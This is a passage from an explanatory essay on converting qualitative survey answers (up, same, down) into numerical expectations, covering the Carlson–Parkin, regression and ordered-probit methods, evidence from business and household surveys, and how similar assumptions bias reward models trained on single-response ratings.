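With the shares from the first ifo example, the estimated mean is μ = 0.83*b* + 0.17*a*. If *a* stays at −0.2 and *b* rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the estimate rises from 0.13 to 0.22 without any change in the answers. The estimate depends mostly on the upper threshold, *b*, because it is closer to the mean.

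In 1988 Seitz proposed letting both thresholds drift. In this model, each threshold follows a random walk, so its value this quarter is last quarter's value plus a random step. Temporary disturbances can also push it away from that path for a single quarter. The analyst estimates the thresholds with a Kalman filter, an algorithm for tracking quantities that can't be observed directly. Each quarter, the filter puts its previous estimates of *a* and *b* into the formula with the new shares and compares the result with a measured figure. It then adjusts the estimates to reduce the gap, by more if the thresholds tend to drift a lot and by less if the measured figure is noisy.

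Smith and McAleer used a similar model in 1995, with permanent and short-lived shocks to the thresholds. Pesaran and Weale report that Smith and McAleer found it described the data better than the standard method did. But a model with moving thresholds can match past figures more easily because it is more flexible, so a better fit does not prove that respondents' thresholds moved in this way. Henzel and Wollmershäuser repeat Nardo's objection that there is no economic or psychological reason for thresholds to follow a random walk.

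The filter also needs a measured figure to compare its estimates with, but nobody has measured the average expectation. Nardo used the actual change in inflation instead, which again assumes that expectations are unbiased. Seitz had compared respondents' answers about past changes with official figures for those changes. Seitz's method requires a survey that asks about the past and assumes that people use the same thresholds for the future.

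Zuckarelli's own method assigns an inflation rate to each answer without using thresholds. People who answer "up" get the average of all inflation rates from the past four years that were higher than the current one, those who answer "down" get the average of the lower rates, and those who answer "same" get the current rate. Suppose inflation is 2%, the higher rates averaged 2.6% and the lower ones averaged 1.5%. With the shares from the first ifo example, expected inflation is 0.4 × 2.6 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 2.19%.

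Respondents could have known all of these figures when they answered, and the method does not force their expectations to be right on average. Zuckarelli applied it to a survey of German financial analysts from 2003 to 2014. For euro area inflation, the converted expectations missed the actual rate by an average of 0.51 percentage points, compared with 0.79 under the Carlson–Parkin method. A smaller forecast error does not show that the converted expectations are closer to what the analysts expected, since the analysts may have been wrong. Zuckarelli chose the four-year period and recommends trying several.

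## What does the regression method use in place of an assumed distribution?

The Carlson–Parkin method has to assume a distribution because nobody observes how much growth an answer of "up" or "down" represents. The regression method, which Pesaran proposed in 1984, estimates those amounts from past survey answers and official figures. Many business surveys ask firms what happened to their output over the last few months as well as what they expect next, and official figures eventually cover the same months. An analyst can therefore estimate how much growth a reported rise has usually represented and give an expected rise the same value.

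### What an "up" is worth

Suppose that firms reporting a rise grew by α% on average, firms reporting a fall shrank by β%, and the rest did not change. Average growth across all firms is then

x = αU − βD

The analyst first regresses official growth on the shares of firms that reported a rise or a fall. This gives the α and β that best fit the official figures. The analyst then puts the shares of firms that *expect* a rise or a fall into the same formula to get expected growth. Pesaran and Weale show that each firm's rise can differ from α at random, because the differences cancel out in a large sample.

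In *Output Expectations, Uncertainty and the UK Business Cycle*, Lee, Mahony and Mizen (2020) applied the method to three British surveys from 2000 to early 2020. The next table gives their estimates and the growth these imply for two sets of answers, each with a balance of 20.

| | α | β | 30% up, 10% down | 60% up, 40% down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 4.77 | 4.53 | 0.98% | 1.05% |
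| Distribution | 4.26 | 3.18 | 0.96% | 1.28% |
| Services | 2.58 | 1.07 | 0.67% | 1.12% |

If α and β are equal, the formula becomes α(U − D), which is the balance multiplied by a constant. They are nearly equal in manufacturing, so using the balance loses little information there. In services they differ enough that the same balance can correspond to growth of 0.67% or 1.12%.

D'Elia describes a more general version in which every answer has its own value, including "same". It works for any number of categories, and "no answer" can be one of them. In a survey with three answers, the value of "same" is the constant in the regression. The appendix to Cunningham's article gives an equation for British manufacturing with a constant of 0.16 and weights of 0.045 on the percentage of firms reporting a rise and −0.035 on the percentage reporting a fall. "Same" is then worth growth of 0.16%, a rise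 is worth 4.66% and a fall is worth −3.34%.

These weights imply that rises are larger than falls, but the weights in the article's main text, +0.01 and −0.07, imply that falls are much larger. Cunningham does not explain the difference, so the article does not settle which are larger. Both pairs of weights are imprecise because the two shares tend to move together.

### When the size of a rise changes

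Lee and colleagues call it "extremely unlikely" that α and β stay constant. In good times, growing firms probably grow by more and shrinking firms shrink by less. A change in how widely firms' expectations differ also changes α and β. In the earlier example with evenly spread expectations, firms answering "up" in January expected 3% on average and those answering "down" expected −2%. With α fixed at 3 and β at 2, the formula gives 1.3% for February and 1.4% for March, but the true averages were 1% and 2%.

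Pesaran also proposed a non-linear form, in which the average size of a reported rise depends on growth itself. Botsis, Görtz and Sakellaris (2024), in *Quantifying Qualitative Survey Data with Panel Data Structure*, use a version that does this for both rises and falls. If the average rise is α + γ₁x and the average fall is −β + γ₂x, then

x = U(α + γ₁x) + D(−β + γ₂x)

and collecting the terms in x gives

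x = (αU − βD) / (1 − γ₁U − γ₂D)

With α = 3, β = 2, γ₁ = 0.5 and γ₂ = 0, the linear formula gives 0.8% and the non-linear one 1.0% when 40% of firms answer "up" and 20% "down". In a boom with 70% "up" and 10% "down", the linear formula gives 1.9% and the non-linear one 2.9%. The extra parameters make estimation harder, and D'Elia notes that it often fails to converge.

Lee and colleagues instead kept the linear formula and re-estimated α and β as new data arrived. They combined estimates from samples of different lengths and gave more weight to a shorter sample whenever a statistical test detected a change in the relationship. The correlation between converted expectations and actual growth rose from 0.51 to 0.65 in manufacturing, from 0.58 to 0.65 in distribution and from 0.43 to 0.68 in services. In some periods the estimate of one parameter was negative, which would mean that firms reporting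 a rise had shrunk or firms reporting a fall had grown. They replaced such values with 0.01. As with Zuckarelli's method, respondents' actual expectations may still have differed from the converted figures.

### Does "up" mean the same for the future?

Like Seitz's method, the second step assumes that firms use the same thresholds for expectations as for past results. Cunningham doubts this, because firms are less certain about the future and may need to expect a larger change before they answer "up" or "down". The average rise expected by firms that answer "up" would then be larger than α, and the converted expectations would vary too little.

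Cunningham's alternative is to assume that expectations are right on average and use actual growth in their place to estimate the parameters. The two approaches gave clearly different series for British manufacturing. Cunningham found neither fully satisfactory and suggested trying both to see whether they agree.

In 1988 Batchelor and Orr objected that the regression method reintroduces the unbiasedness assumption. The objection clearly applies to Cunningham's alternative, which is also the only option when a survey has no question about the past. It applies only partly to Pesaran's two steps. The first step forces firms' reports about the past to match official figures on average, so it would hide any tendency to overstate recent growth, but it still allows expectations to be biased.

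For example, suppose α and β are both 4. On average, 35% of firms report a rise and 25% a fall, which converts to growth of 0.4%. If 45% typically expect a rise and 20% a fall, expected growth is 1.0%, so firms are too optimistic by 0.6 percentage points. The Carlson–Parkin method would remove this gap when setting λ. Pesaran's method can detect it, but only if "up" means the same in both questions.

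### Which way to run the regression

Pesaran's method predicts official growth from the survey shares. Like any ordinary regression, it treats the variable it predicts, here official growth, as the one containing the errors. Cunningham, Richard Smith and Martin Weale argued that the measurement error is instead in the survey answers, and that the revised official figures are right on average. Their method, reverse regression, predicts the shares from official growth and then inverts the result.

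The direction of the regression can change the slope greatly. Suppose the balance rises by 10 points for each percentage point of growth, but every survey is 10 points too high or too low.

| Quarter | Official growth | Survey error | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1% | +10 | 0 |
| 2 | −1% | −10 | −20 |
| 3 | 1% | +10 | 20 |
| 4 | 1% | −10 | 0 |

A regression of growth on the balance gives a slope of 0.05, so a balance of 20 means growth of 1%. A regression of the balance on growth gives the true slope, 10. Inverting it gives 0.1, so a balance of 20 means growth of 2%. Cunningham writes that choosing the wrong direction only reduces precision, but here it halves the slope.

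Which regression is better depends on the purpose. In the one quarter with a balance of 20, growth was 1%, so the first regression gives the better forecast. Its forecast moves less with the balance because part of any high balance is likely to be error. The second regression is better for estimating how strongly firms' answers respond to growth.

The ratio of the two slopes is R², the share of the variation that the regression explains. Cunningham's equation for manufacturing had a slope of 0.04 and an R² of 0.37. Ten extra points on the balance therefore mean 0.4 points more growth under one regression and about 1.1 points more under the other. Cunningham reports very small differences between the series from the reverse and ordinary regressions, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

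The full method has one equation for the share of rises and one for the share of falls. To keep the shares between 0 and 100%, it uses the logarithm of the share divided by the remainder. Cunningham's estimates were

ln(U / (1 − U)) = −1.26 + 0.24x

ln(D / (1 − D)) = −1.26 − 0.27x

If 30% of firms report a rise and 20% report a fall, the first equation gives growth of 1.7% and the second gives 0.5%. The analyst combines the two estimates using the weights that minimize the expected error. The two equations have errors of about the same size here, so the result is close to the midpoint, 1.1%.

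### Using firms' previous answers

The errors in Cunningham's two equations tended to persist from one quarter to the next, possibly because a firm's answer depends on its previous one. Mitchell, Smith and Weale (2002), in *Quantification of Qualitative Firm-Level Survey Data*, therefore let the thresholds vary and sorted firms by their previous answer.

Suppose 60% of firms that said "up" last quarter say "up" this quarter, along with 20% of those that said "same" and 10% of those that said "down". If last quarter's shares were 40% "up", 40% "same" and 20% "down", 34% of firms say "up" this quarter. If they were 20%, 40% and 40%, only 24% do. An analyst who saw only the totals would think the quarter was weaker in the second case, although firms with the same previous answer responded identically in both cases.

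Each of the three groups has two independent shares, so the method has six equations instead of two. Pesaran and Weale report that these equations fitted past data better and that their errors persisted much less. The method needs each firm's answers, which survey institutes do not normally publish.

Mitchell, Mouratidis and Weale (2004), in *The impact of survey aggregation methods on the quality of business survey*, went further and gave each firm's answers their own values. In the simplest version, the value of a firm's "up" is the average growth of total manufacturing output in the periods when that firm said "up". The values of "same" and "down" are calculated the same way. The indicator is the average of these values across firms. A firm that says "up" only in strong booms gets a high value for it, so the method does not assume that firms share thresholds.

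This flexibility makes it easy to fit the past too closely. If every firm had answered only once, each in a different quarter, each answer would receive that quarter's official growth rate. The indicator would then match the official series perfectly even if the answers were random. British firms had answered about nine times on average, so each firm's three values were based on about three quarterly answers each. The indicator also varies too little, because firms whose answers are unrelated to output get nearly the same value for every answer. The researchers corrected this with a final regression on official growth.

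### Converting the forecasts of individual firms

All of these methods estimate growth for a whole industry or economy, whereas Botsis and colleagues estimated each firm's expectations for its own sales. They matched monthly survey answers from Greek manufacturers with the firms' published accounts for 1998 to 2015, which gave them 799 firms, 25,764 monthly answers and 4,104 annual sales figures.

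For each firm and year, they calculated the share of answers expecting sales to increase, P, and the share expecting them to decrease, N, giving more weight to months that usually have higher output. They used the non-linear formula with P and N in place of U and D. The survey did not record numerical expectations, so they estimated the parameters from actual sales growth. They also added two terms, based on each firm's average answer over all years, to allow for habitual optimism or pessimism.

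The value of an answer changed with the economy. In the boom up to 2008, α was 0.190 and β was 0.151. In the slump that followed, α fell to 0.104 and β rose to 0.238. With the terms for a firm's habits left out, a firm that answered "increase" all year would have expected growth of about 14% in the boom and 7% in the slump. The equation explained only 4% of the variation in sales growth in the boom and 6% in the slump. These low figures could mean either that firms forecast badly or that the conversion missed much of what they expected.

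Estimating expectations from actual sales again requires an assumption about forecast errors. Botsis and colleagues assume that these errors are unrelated to the forecast, reasoning that a firm would otherwise have corrected its forecast. This rules out, for instance, that firms with high forecasts are usually too optimistic. The average forecast error was zero, largely because of this assumption. They also assume that firms do not change their outlook drastically during the year, so they advise leaving out years such as 2020.

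The converted forecasts had the same sign as the average of the firm's monthly answers in 94% of cases, and in every case where all the year's answers agreed. This is weak evidence, because a formula with positive α and β will nearly always turn a year of "increase" answers into positive growth.

A comparison with British firms is more informative. Botsis and colleagues found 47 manufacturers that had answered the monthly questions and also given the Office for National Statistics a numerical forecast of their annual turnover. They estimated the parameters from 2,502 annual turnover figures, then compared the errors of the resulting forecasts with the errors of the firms' own forecasts. Both errors are measured against the same actual growth, so any difference between them comes from the forecasts. About half of the converted forecasts were within five percentage points of the firm's own,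 and about nine in ten were within 14 points.

Botsis and colleagues consider this close, because the firms' forecast errors had a standard deviation of 31 points. But those errors include surprises in actual sales, which the conversion did not have to predict. A fairer comparison is with how much the firms' forecasts differed from one another. If most firms expected growth between 0 and 10%, assigning 5% to every firm would have come just as close.

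## How accurate are the survey methods when the true figures are known?

The most direct test of a conversion method uses a survey in which the same people gave both a category and a number. Researchers convert the categories and compare the result with the numbers. Few surveys ask for both, so Botsis and colleagues had data from only 47 British firms. Larger studies cover American and Swedish households, stock market forecasters and British manufacturers. Their results range from a close match to almost no match.

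### Are the respondents' own numbers true?

Much of the evidence comes from the University of Michigan's Survey of Consumers. Interviewers ask whether prices will go up, go down or stay the same over the next 12 months, and then by how many per cent. People who answer "stay the same" get a follow-up question, because some mean that prices will keep rising at the same rate. Zhao (2021), in *Uncertainty and Disagreement of Inflation Expectations*, used 294,055 answers from March 1982 to December 2020 and counted people who meant "the same rate" as expecting a rise.

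The numerical answers in this survey are also flawed. Since 2010, actual inflation has averaged 1.7%, but more than 15% of the answers have been above 5% in absolute value, and over a fifth of those were at least 10%. Zhao's converted series was less biased than the average of the numerical answers. Zhao therefore treats the category and the number as two imperfect reports of the same expectation.

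Many survey respondents cannot give a numerical answer. Jonung's *Uncertainty of Inflationary Perceptions and Expectations* found that Swedish households were rarely unsure whether prices would rise or fall, but about 45% answered "don't know" when asked for a rate. Comparing category answers with numerical ones leaves these people out, and they may use the categories differently from everyone else.

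### Good averages from badly ordered answers

All the conversion methods assume that people who choose a higher category expect a higher number. Maag tested this with Swedish consumers and found that their answers about future inflation did not follow the assumed order.

The wording of the European question may be responsible, because it asks people to compare future price rises with present ones. Suppose one consumer thinks inflation is 1% and expects 3%, while another thinks it is 6% and expects 4%. The first answers that prices will rise faster and the second that they will rise more slowly, even though the second expects higher inflation.

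Even so, Maag's converted series was highly correlated with the average of the consumers' numbers. But estimates can be highly correlated with the true figures and still be wrong. If the true averages in three consecutive months were 1%, 2% and 3% and a method gave 3%, 5% and 7%, the correlation would be perfect, but every estimate would be too high and the changes would be twice their true size.

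Breitung and Schmeling attribute the weak correlation they found for stock market forecasts mainly to thresholds that were asymmetric and changed over time. Differences between forecasters seemed to matter little. They conclude that categorical answers may not be very useful for deriving numerical forecasts.

### Which errors cancel out

The Carlson–Parkin formulas may help explain why changing thresholds would do more harm than differences between people. Suppose expectations follow a normal curve with an average of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 1%, and the analyst assumes that everyone's indifference band runs from −1% to 1%. The next table shows what the formulas give if this assumption is right, and if it is wrong in three ways.

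| Actual thresholds | Estimated average | Estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| −1% and 1% for everyone | 0.50% | 1.00% |
| Each person's band shifted at random, with a standard deviation of 1% | 0.50% | 1.41% |
| −0.7% and 1.3% for everyone | 0.20% | 1.00% |
| −2% and 2% for everyone | 0.25% | 0.50% |

Random differences in people's thresholds for answering "up" don't change the estimated average, because in a large sample the people who answer "up" too readily offset those who answer it too reluctantly. These differences do increase the estimated spread, because the formulas cannot separate variation in thresholds from variation in expectations. The two variances add, so if thresholds and expectations each have a standard deviation of 1, the estimated standard deviation is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 instead of 1.

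An error that all respondents share does not average out. With thresholds of −0.7% and 1.3%, the estimate is always 0.3 points too low, and with a band twice as wide as assumed, it is always half the true average. Neither error reduces the correlation with the true averages if the thresholds stay the same from month to month. If they move, the analyst mistakes the movement for a change in expectations, and the correlation falls.

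This would account for both sets of results. The thresholds assumed for Swedish consumers could have been wrong for years without weakening the correlation, while the stock market forecasters' thresholds changed. Forecasters might plausibly ignore a small expected gain in a turbulent market but report it in a calm one.

The errors cancel only when there are many respondents, so a reward model trained on three ratings per response would benefit little. Cancellation also requires thresholds to be unrelated to expectations. In Zhao's estimates, people with lower incomes and less education tend to expect higher inflation and have wider bands, so their errors would not cancel completely.

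### Asking people for their thresholds

In July 2004, Henzel and Wollmershäuser asked the experts in ifo's World Economic Survey directly for their thresholds. They asked each expert for the current inflation rate in their country, how high the expected rate would have to be for the expert to mark "higher", and how low it would have to be to mark "lower". Of the 437 experts who replied, 285 gave usable answers, with inflation rates from −1.5% to 22%.

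Measured as changes from the current rate, the thresholds were on average

upper threshold = 0.27 + 0.153 × current inflation

lower threshold = −0.23 − 0.134 × current inflation

When inflation is 2%, experts answer "higher" only if they expect it to rise by at least 0.58 percentage points, and "lower" only if they expect it to fall by at least 0.50 points. At 10% inflation, these thresholds are 1.80 and 1.57 points. Henzel and Wollmershäuser relate this to the Weber–Fechner law in psychology, which holds that the smallest change people notice is proportional to the starting level. The thresholds do not follow the law exactly, because at zero inflation the experts would still ignore a change of about a quarter of a point.

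About 60% of the experts gave a symmetric band, 26% needed a larger change to answer "higher" than to answer "lower", and 14% the reverse. The two slopes, 0.153 and 0.134, were too close to reject symmetry.

For the same survey, the Carlson–Parkin method puts λ at 0.27 for Germany and 0.72 for Japan, although inflation was generally lower in Japan and the experts' own answers would therefore imply a narrower band there. With the thresholds the experts reported, forecasts were too high by 0.30 points on average for the United Kingdom and 0.20 for Italy, though the evidence of bias was weaker than for the United States. Forecasts for France, Germany, Japan and the euro area showed no clear bias. The unbiasedness assumption therefore seems acceptable for some countries and wrong for others, and an analyst who relies on it cannot tell where it holds.

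The experts' answers have two weaknesses as evidence. First, Henzel and Wollmershäuser excluded 37 experts who gave the same figure for current inflation and both thresholds. Some of these experts may have meant that any change at all would make them answer "higher" or "lower", and if so, excluding them makes the typical band look too wide. Second, Henzel and Wollmershäuser compared experts in different countries in a single month, and assumed that one country's experts would widen their band in the same way if inflation rose. In 1986, Batchelor estimated bands for eight European countries with the Carlson–Parkin method and also rejected a constant band, but found that higher inflation made the bands narrower.

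### Letting thresholds differ between people

A researcher who has each person's answers can estimate thresholds without asking respondents for them. Lahiri and Zhao (2015), in another article called *Quantifying survey expectations*, did this for the Michigan survey with a hierarchical ordered probit. This model lets the thresholds vary with respondents' characteristics, whereas an ordinary ordered probit gives everyone the same thresholds.

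Zhao's later version of the model has four equations for each person *i* in month *t*:

average expectation: μᵢₜ = mₜ + xᵢₜβ₀

lower threshold: aᵢₜ = −exp(wᵢₜβ₁)

upper threshold: bᵢₜ = aᵢₜ + exp(wᵢₜβ₂)

standard deviation: σᵢₜ = exp(sₜ + zᵢₜβ₃)

*m* and *s* change every month but are the same for every respondent. *x*, *w* and *z* stand for the respondent's characteristics, and the β's measure their effects. Age, sex, income, education and region can affect all four quantities. Personal finances, views of business conditions and recently heard news can affect the expectation and the standard deviation, but not the thresholds. Because an exponential is always positive, the lower threshold stays below zero and the upper threshold stays above the lower one.

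Suppose one person's band runs from −1% to 1.5% and another's from −0.5% to 0.5%, and both expect prices to rise by 1%. The first person answers "same" and the second answers "up". An analyst using the standard method would think they expected different inflation rates. If people with similar characteristics show this pattern over many months, the hierarchical model can attribute at least part of the difference in answers to their thresholds.

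Lahiri and Zhao found strong evidence against the Carlson–Parkin assumptions that thresholds are constant, symmetric and shared by everyone, and that expectations are right on average. Their model came closer than the standard method to the households' own numbers. It tracked those numbers well in quite different periods once Lahiri and Zhao replaced the last assumption with a calibration that could change over time. Part of the improvement therefore came from letting the calibration vary, which does not require data on individuals.

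Zhao's version takes its unit from the average inflation rate over the previous 12 months and lets the conversion factor drift. This avoids using outcomes that respondents could not have known. But it assumes that expectations stay roughly in line with recent inflation, and that assumption may fail when people expect a sudden change.

In Zhao's estimates, well-educated men with high incomes had the narrowest bands. For older people, men, and people with more income or education, the lower threshold was closer to zero, so a smaller expected fall was enough for them to answer that prices would fall.

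The evidence on where the thresholds lie is weaker than the evidence on how far apart they are. If a group's average expectation and both of its thresholds rise by half a point, its answers stay the same. The model can tell a shift in expectations from a shift in thresholds only because it adds up the effects of characteristics for expectations but puts them through an exponential function for thresholds. Nobody has shown that people's expectations and thresholds follow these formulas. The distance between the thresholds is easier to estimate, provided that expectations rise and fall by the same amount in different groups, because a group whose thresholds are further apart then keeps answering "same" through larger changes.

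### Measuring disagreement

Economists also use these methods to estimate how much respondents disagree, and here the comparisons point in different directions. For the spread of Swedish consumers' beliefs, Maag found that a simple index of qualitative variation did better than the probability method. With three answers, the index is

1.5 × (1 − U² − S² − D²)

The index is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when each answer has a third of respondents. It ignores the order of the categories, so it is 0.75 whether respondents split evenly between "up" and "down" or between "up" and "same". Ignoring the order is usually a drawback, but it may have been an advantage in Sweden, where the answers did not follow the expected order.

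In 2015 Mokinski, Sheng and Yang proposed a measure that keeps the order of the answers. It modifies the Carlson–Parkin formula for the standard deviation by replacing the normal curve with a t-distribution, which has fatter tails, and by allowing λ to drift over time.

Zhao compared several measures with the standard deviation of the numerical answers in the Michigan survey. The measure by Mokinski and colleagues, a version of the probability method, explained 55% of the variation in that standard deviation over time. The index of qualitative variation and four other simple measures each explained about 22% to 37%. The index had beaten the probability method in Sweden, but this version of the method was clearly better on the American data.

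The drifting λ may explain much of this. Most Americans in the survey answer that prices will go up, so the simple measures mostly just rise when the share answering "up" falls. They don't change when people who all expect a rise start to disagree about its size. Mokinski and colleagues' measure can partly capture this disagreement, because its λ follows past inflation, and people's numerical answers are more spread out when they expect higher inflation. Some of its accuracy may therefore come from the official inflation figures rather than the survey answers.

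Zhao's hierarchical model is also meant to separate disagreement between people from each person's uncertainty. The two estimates together explained 54% of the variation, about as much as the measure by Mokinski and colleagues. The split is open to question because the model treats differences it can predict from people's characteristics as disagreement and the remaining variation as uncertainty. Two women of the same age, income and education who have heard the same news may still expect different inflation rates, and the model would count this difference as uncertainty even if both were sure of their answers.

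### Individual firms

Averages across many respondents can be accurate even if each answer contains very little information. Lui, Mitchell and Weale (2010), in *Qualitative Business Surveys*, measured how informative a single firm's answer is. They matched 807 British manufacturers' answers to a Confederation of British Industry survey with the sales figures the same firms gave the Office for National Statistics between 2000 and 2004. The survey asked about the trend in output over the past three months, or over the past four months in surveys before July 2003.

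The next table shows average monthly sales growth for the firms that gave each answer. Lui and colleagues adjusted the sales for prices and limited the influence of extreme values.

| Answer | Growth in the survey month | Growth one month earlier | Growth two months earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0.65% | −0.15% | −1.20% |
| Same | 0.46% | 0.72% | 0.13% |
| Up | 0.06% | 0.79% | 2.64% |

The answers are not clearly related to growth in the survey month, probably because firms filled in the form by the middle of that month. They fit growth two months earlier much better. Firms answering "up" had grown by 3.8 percentage points more on average than firms answering "down", a difference far too large to be due to chance.

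But growth varied widely among firms that gave the same answer. Judging from the study's sampling errors, growth two months earlier had a standard deviation of about 24 points among firms answering "up". If growth followed a normal curve, a firm that answered "up" would have grown faster in that month than one that answered "down" only about 54% of the time. A fairer test would show a closer match, because the survey asks about output over several months and sales in a single month also depend on the season and on stocks, but one firm's answer would still be poor evidence of how much that firm grew.

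Lui and colleagues also estimated an ordered probit for 96 firms that had answered at least 12 months in a row. With the standard deviation of the error set to 1, sales growth of 10% two months earlier raised the latent value by only about 0.07. Having answered "up" rather than "same" the month before raised it by 1.03. Consecutive answers cover overlapping periods, which explains some of this persistence. The thresholds, −0.85 and 0.93, were nearly symmetric around zero.

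The researchers found no significant lasting differences between the firms' thresholds. This matches the result for stock market forecasters but not for American households. Households may differ from one another more than firms do. The model also takes each firm's last two answers into account, which could hide a lasting tendency to answer "up" or "down".

Firms' expectations were a worse guide to the true figures than their reports about the past. In *The utility of expectational data* (2011), the same three economists found that firms' expectations were rational forecasts of the category they would later report, but not of their numerical growth. A firm can correctly predict that it will answer "same" without knowing where in that band its growth will fall. The working paper of the same name found that answers about the past contained some information about the numbers, while answers about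 the future contained none. The economists suggest that such surveys are more useful for estimating current growth than for forecasting it. Their result also casts doubt on the second step of the regression method, which gives an expected rise the same value as a reported one.

Together, these weak signals can still give a useful estimate for a whole industry. *A Bayesian Indicator of Manufacturing Output from Qualitative Business Panel Survey Data* uses an ordered model to relate each British firm's answers to official output, then combines the results. The combined indicator can give more accurate early estimates of manufacturing growth.

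### Calm and volatile periods

The Carlson–Parkin method takes more work than the balance and improves on it mainly when the economy is unstable. Vermeulen (2014), in *An evaluation of business survey indices for short-term forecasting*, used German and American business surveys to forecast the growth of industrial production. The method did no better than the balance during the Great Moderation, the period of unusually steady growth from the 1980s until the financial crisis, but it did better in the more volatile periods before and after.

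The shares themselves suggest why.

| Up / same / down | Balance | Carlson–Parkin average |
|---|---|---|
| 30% / 50% / 20% | 10 | 0.23λ |
| 35% / 50% / 15% | 20 | 0.46λ |
| 80% / 18% / 2% | 78 | 2.39λ |

In calm times, most months resemble the first two rows. From the first row to the second, the balance doubles and the Carlson–Parkin average almost exactly doubles, so forecasts based on either will be nearly the same. From the second to the third, the balance becomes 3.9 times as large and the Carlson–Parkin average 5.2 times as large. When nearly every firm is growing, many are probably growing fast, and only the Carlson–Parkin method accounts for this, through its normal curve.

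Agreement with the balance is therefore a poor measure of accuracy in the periods when the choice of method matters. *When all we have is not enough* compared methods for converting survey answers into inflation expectations in European Union countries from January 2002 to June 2019. Its main criterion was correlation with the balance, subject to further conditions on direction and forecast accuracy. It recommended probability methods over regression and found that the normal distribution, though the most common choice, was not the best. But a method that only multiplied the balance by a constant would score perfectly on the main criterion.

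In Vermeulen's earlier study, the shape of the distribution made little difference outside the financial crisis, so it seems to matter less than the thresholds. Assuming constant thresholds looks most damaging for tracking expectations over time. The unbiasedness assumption mainly distorts estimates of their level, and the assumption that everyone shares the same thresholds mainly distorts estimates of disagreement.

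None of these comparisons covers the inflation of 2021–2023, which would be a severe test of constant thresholds. Suppose 40% of experts answer "higher", 50% "about the same" and 10% "lower". With the thresholds that experts reported to Henzel and Wollmershäuser, these answers imply an expected rise of 0.40 percentage points when inflation is 2%, and 1.24 points when it is 10%. An analyst who kept the thresholds fixed at their values for 2% inflation would report 0.40 points in both cases.

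## What do reward models trained on ratings of single responses assume?

The usual method for training a reward model on single-response ratings treats the category numbers as measurements. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues added a small layer to a large language model. The layer converts the language model's internal representation of a finished response into five numbers, one for each quality that the raters scored from 0 to 4. Training adjusts the whole model to reduce the squared difference between these numbers and the raters' average scores.

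### Learning the average rating

Suppose a share pₖ of raters would give a response the rating *k*. If the model predicts *r*, the expected squared error is

Σ pₖ(k − r)² = (average rating − r)² + variance of the ratings

The variance does not depend on *r*, so the best prediction is the average rating, and the model is not trained to predict how much raters disagree.

HelpSteer2 discarded the spread even earlier, by averaging the ratings before training. A model trained on one rating per response, as in the first HelpSteer, also loses the spread, because it cannot tell very similar responses apart and so predicts the average of their ratings.

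The recipe also assumes equal spacing, as the weighted balance does, because squared error counts every one-point step as the same size.

### Where the scale stops

The average rating can mislead even when the categories are equally spaced. Suppose raters' latent values for a response follow a normal curve, and the thresholds between the ratings 1 to 5 lie at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Two responses have a latent mean of 4.0, but raters disagree more about the second, so its standard deviation is 2 rather than 0.5. The first response's average rating is about 4.0 and the second's is about 3.7, because the scale records even very high latent values as 5 but has more room below the mean for low ones.

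| Spread | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 4.00 |
| 2 | 11% | 12% | 17% | 20% | 40% | 3.67 |

A rater with a latent value of 2 can answer 2, but a rater with a latent value of 6 can only answer 5. The scale cuts off the high values and keeps most of the low ones, so the average falls. The opposite happens near the bottom of the scale, where a latent mean of 2 with a spread of 2 gives an average of 2.33. As a side effect, a squared-error reward model gives rewards that are too low for good responses that divide raters and too high for bad responses that divide them.

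HelpSteer2's ratings are high enough for this to matter. Helpfulness averages 2.87 out of 4, which would be 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 5, and coherence averages 3.64 out of 4. Raters also often disagree. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found that for 43% of HelpSteer2 responses, the individual helpfulness ratings were at least two points apart.

Liddell and Kruschke warn of three errors, which arise because the average rating depends on both the latent mean and the spread. The thresholds above can produce all three.

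| Error | First response | Second response | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| False difference | mean 4.0, spread 0.5 | mean 4.0, spread 2 | 4.00 and 3.67 |
| Missed difference | mean 3.67, spread 0.5 | mean 4.0, spread 2 | 3.67 and 3.67 |
| Reversal | mean 3.8, spread 0.5 | mean 4.0, spread 2 | 3.80 and 3.67 |

In one example from *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, a t test, which treats stars as ordinary numbers, and an ordered probit gave opposite results about which of two films people liked more. The probit fitted the star ratings much better. The paper also shows that averaging several ordinal measurements does not reduce the errors caused by treating them as ordinary numbers, and that there is no sure way to detect these errors from the averages alone.

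For any one response, chance distorts the average rating more than the ceiling does. With three raters and a spread of 2, the average typically misses its expected value by about 0.8 points, while the ceiling lowers it by 0.33. But a reward model learns from thousands of responses, and chance errors tend to cancel out across similar ones. The ceiling lowers the ratings of all good responses that raters disagree about, so that error doesn't cancel out, and the model learns it more precisely with more data.

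### Estimating the thresholds

Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordered probit models. Afsharrad and colleagues apply such models to graded comparisons, but the models also work for single ratings, where the latent value is the score of one response instead of the difference between two. Training estimates the thresholds between rating categories along with the scores, so the categories need not be equally wide.

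This does not solve the ceiling problem if the model assumes the same spread for every response, as the standard version does. With the thresholds at their true positions and the spread set to 1, the best-fitting scores for the two responses are 4.04 and 3.74, even though both have a latent mean of 4.0, so the false difference shrinks only from 0.33 to 0.30. A model that also estimates a spread for each response would get 4.0 for both, given enough ratings. With three ratings per response, it would have to learn from the text which responses tend to divide people.

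Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained an ordinal reward model without paid raters. They took conversations between the public and chatbots, and had a language model classify the user's reply to each response as a rejection, a correction, neutral, positive engagement or clear satisfaction. Dropping the neutral cases left about 186,000 responses, with labels from 1 to 4. For each response, the reward model estimates the probabilities that its label is above 1, above 2 and above 3.

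They chose this approach partly because it does not assume uniform intervals. But the final reward is

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the reward is 2.7, which is the expected label. Using the expected label as the reward again treats the labels as equally spaced. Dropping the neutral category makes this assumption doubtful, because "correction" and "positive engagement" were two steps apart on the original scale and are now one step apart.

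| Predicted feedback | Reward, labels 1, 2, 3, 4 | Reward, labels 1, 2, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% correction, 40% satisfaction | 2.80 | 3.20 |
| 25% rejection, 75% engagement | 2.50 | 3.25 |

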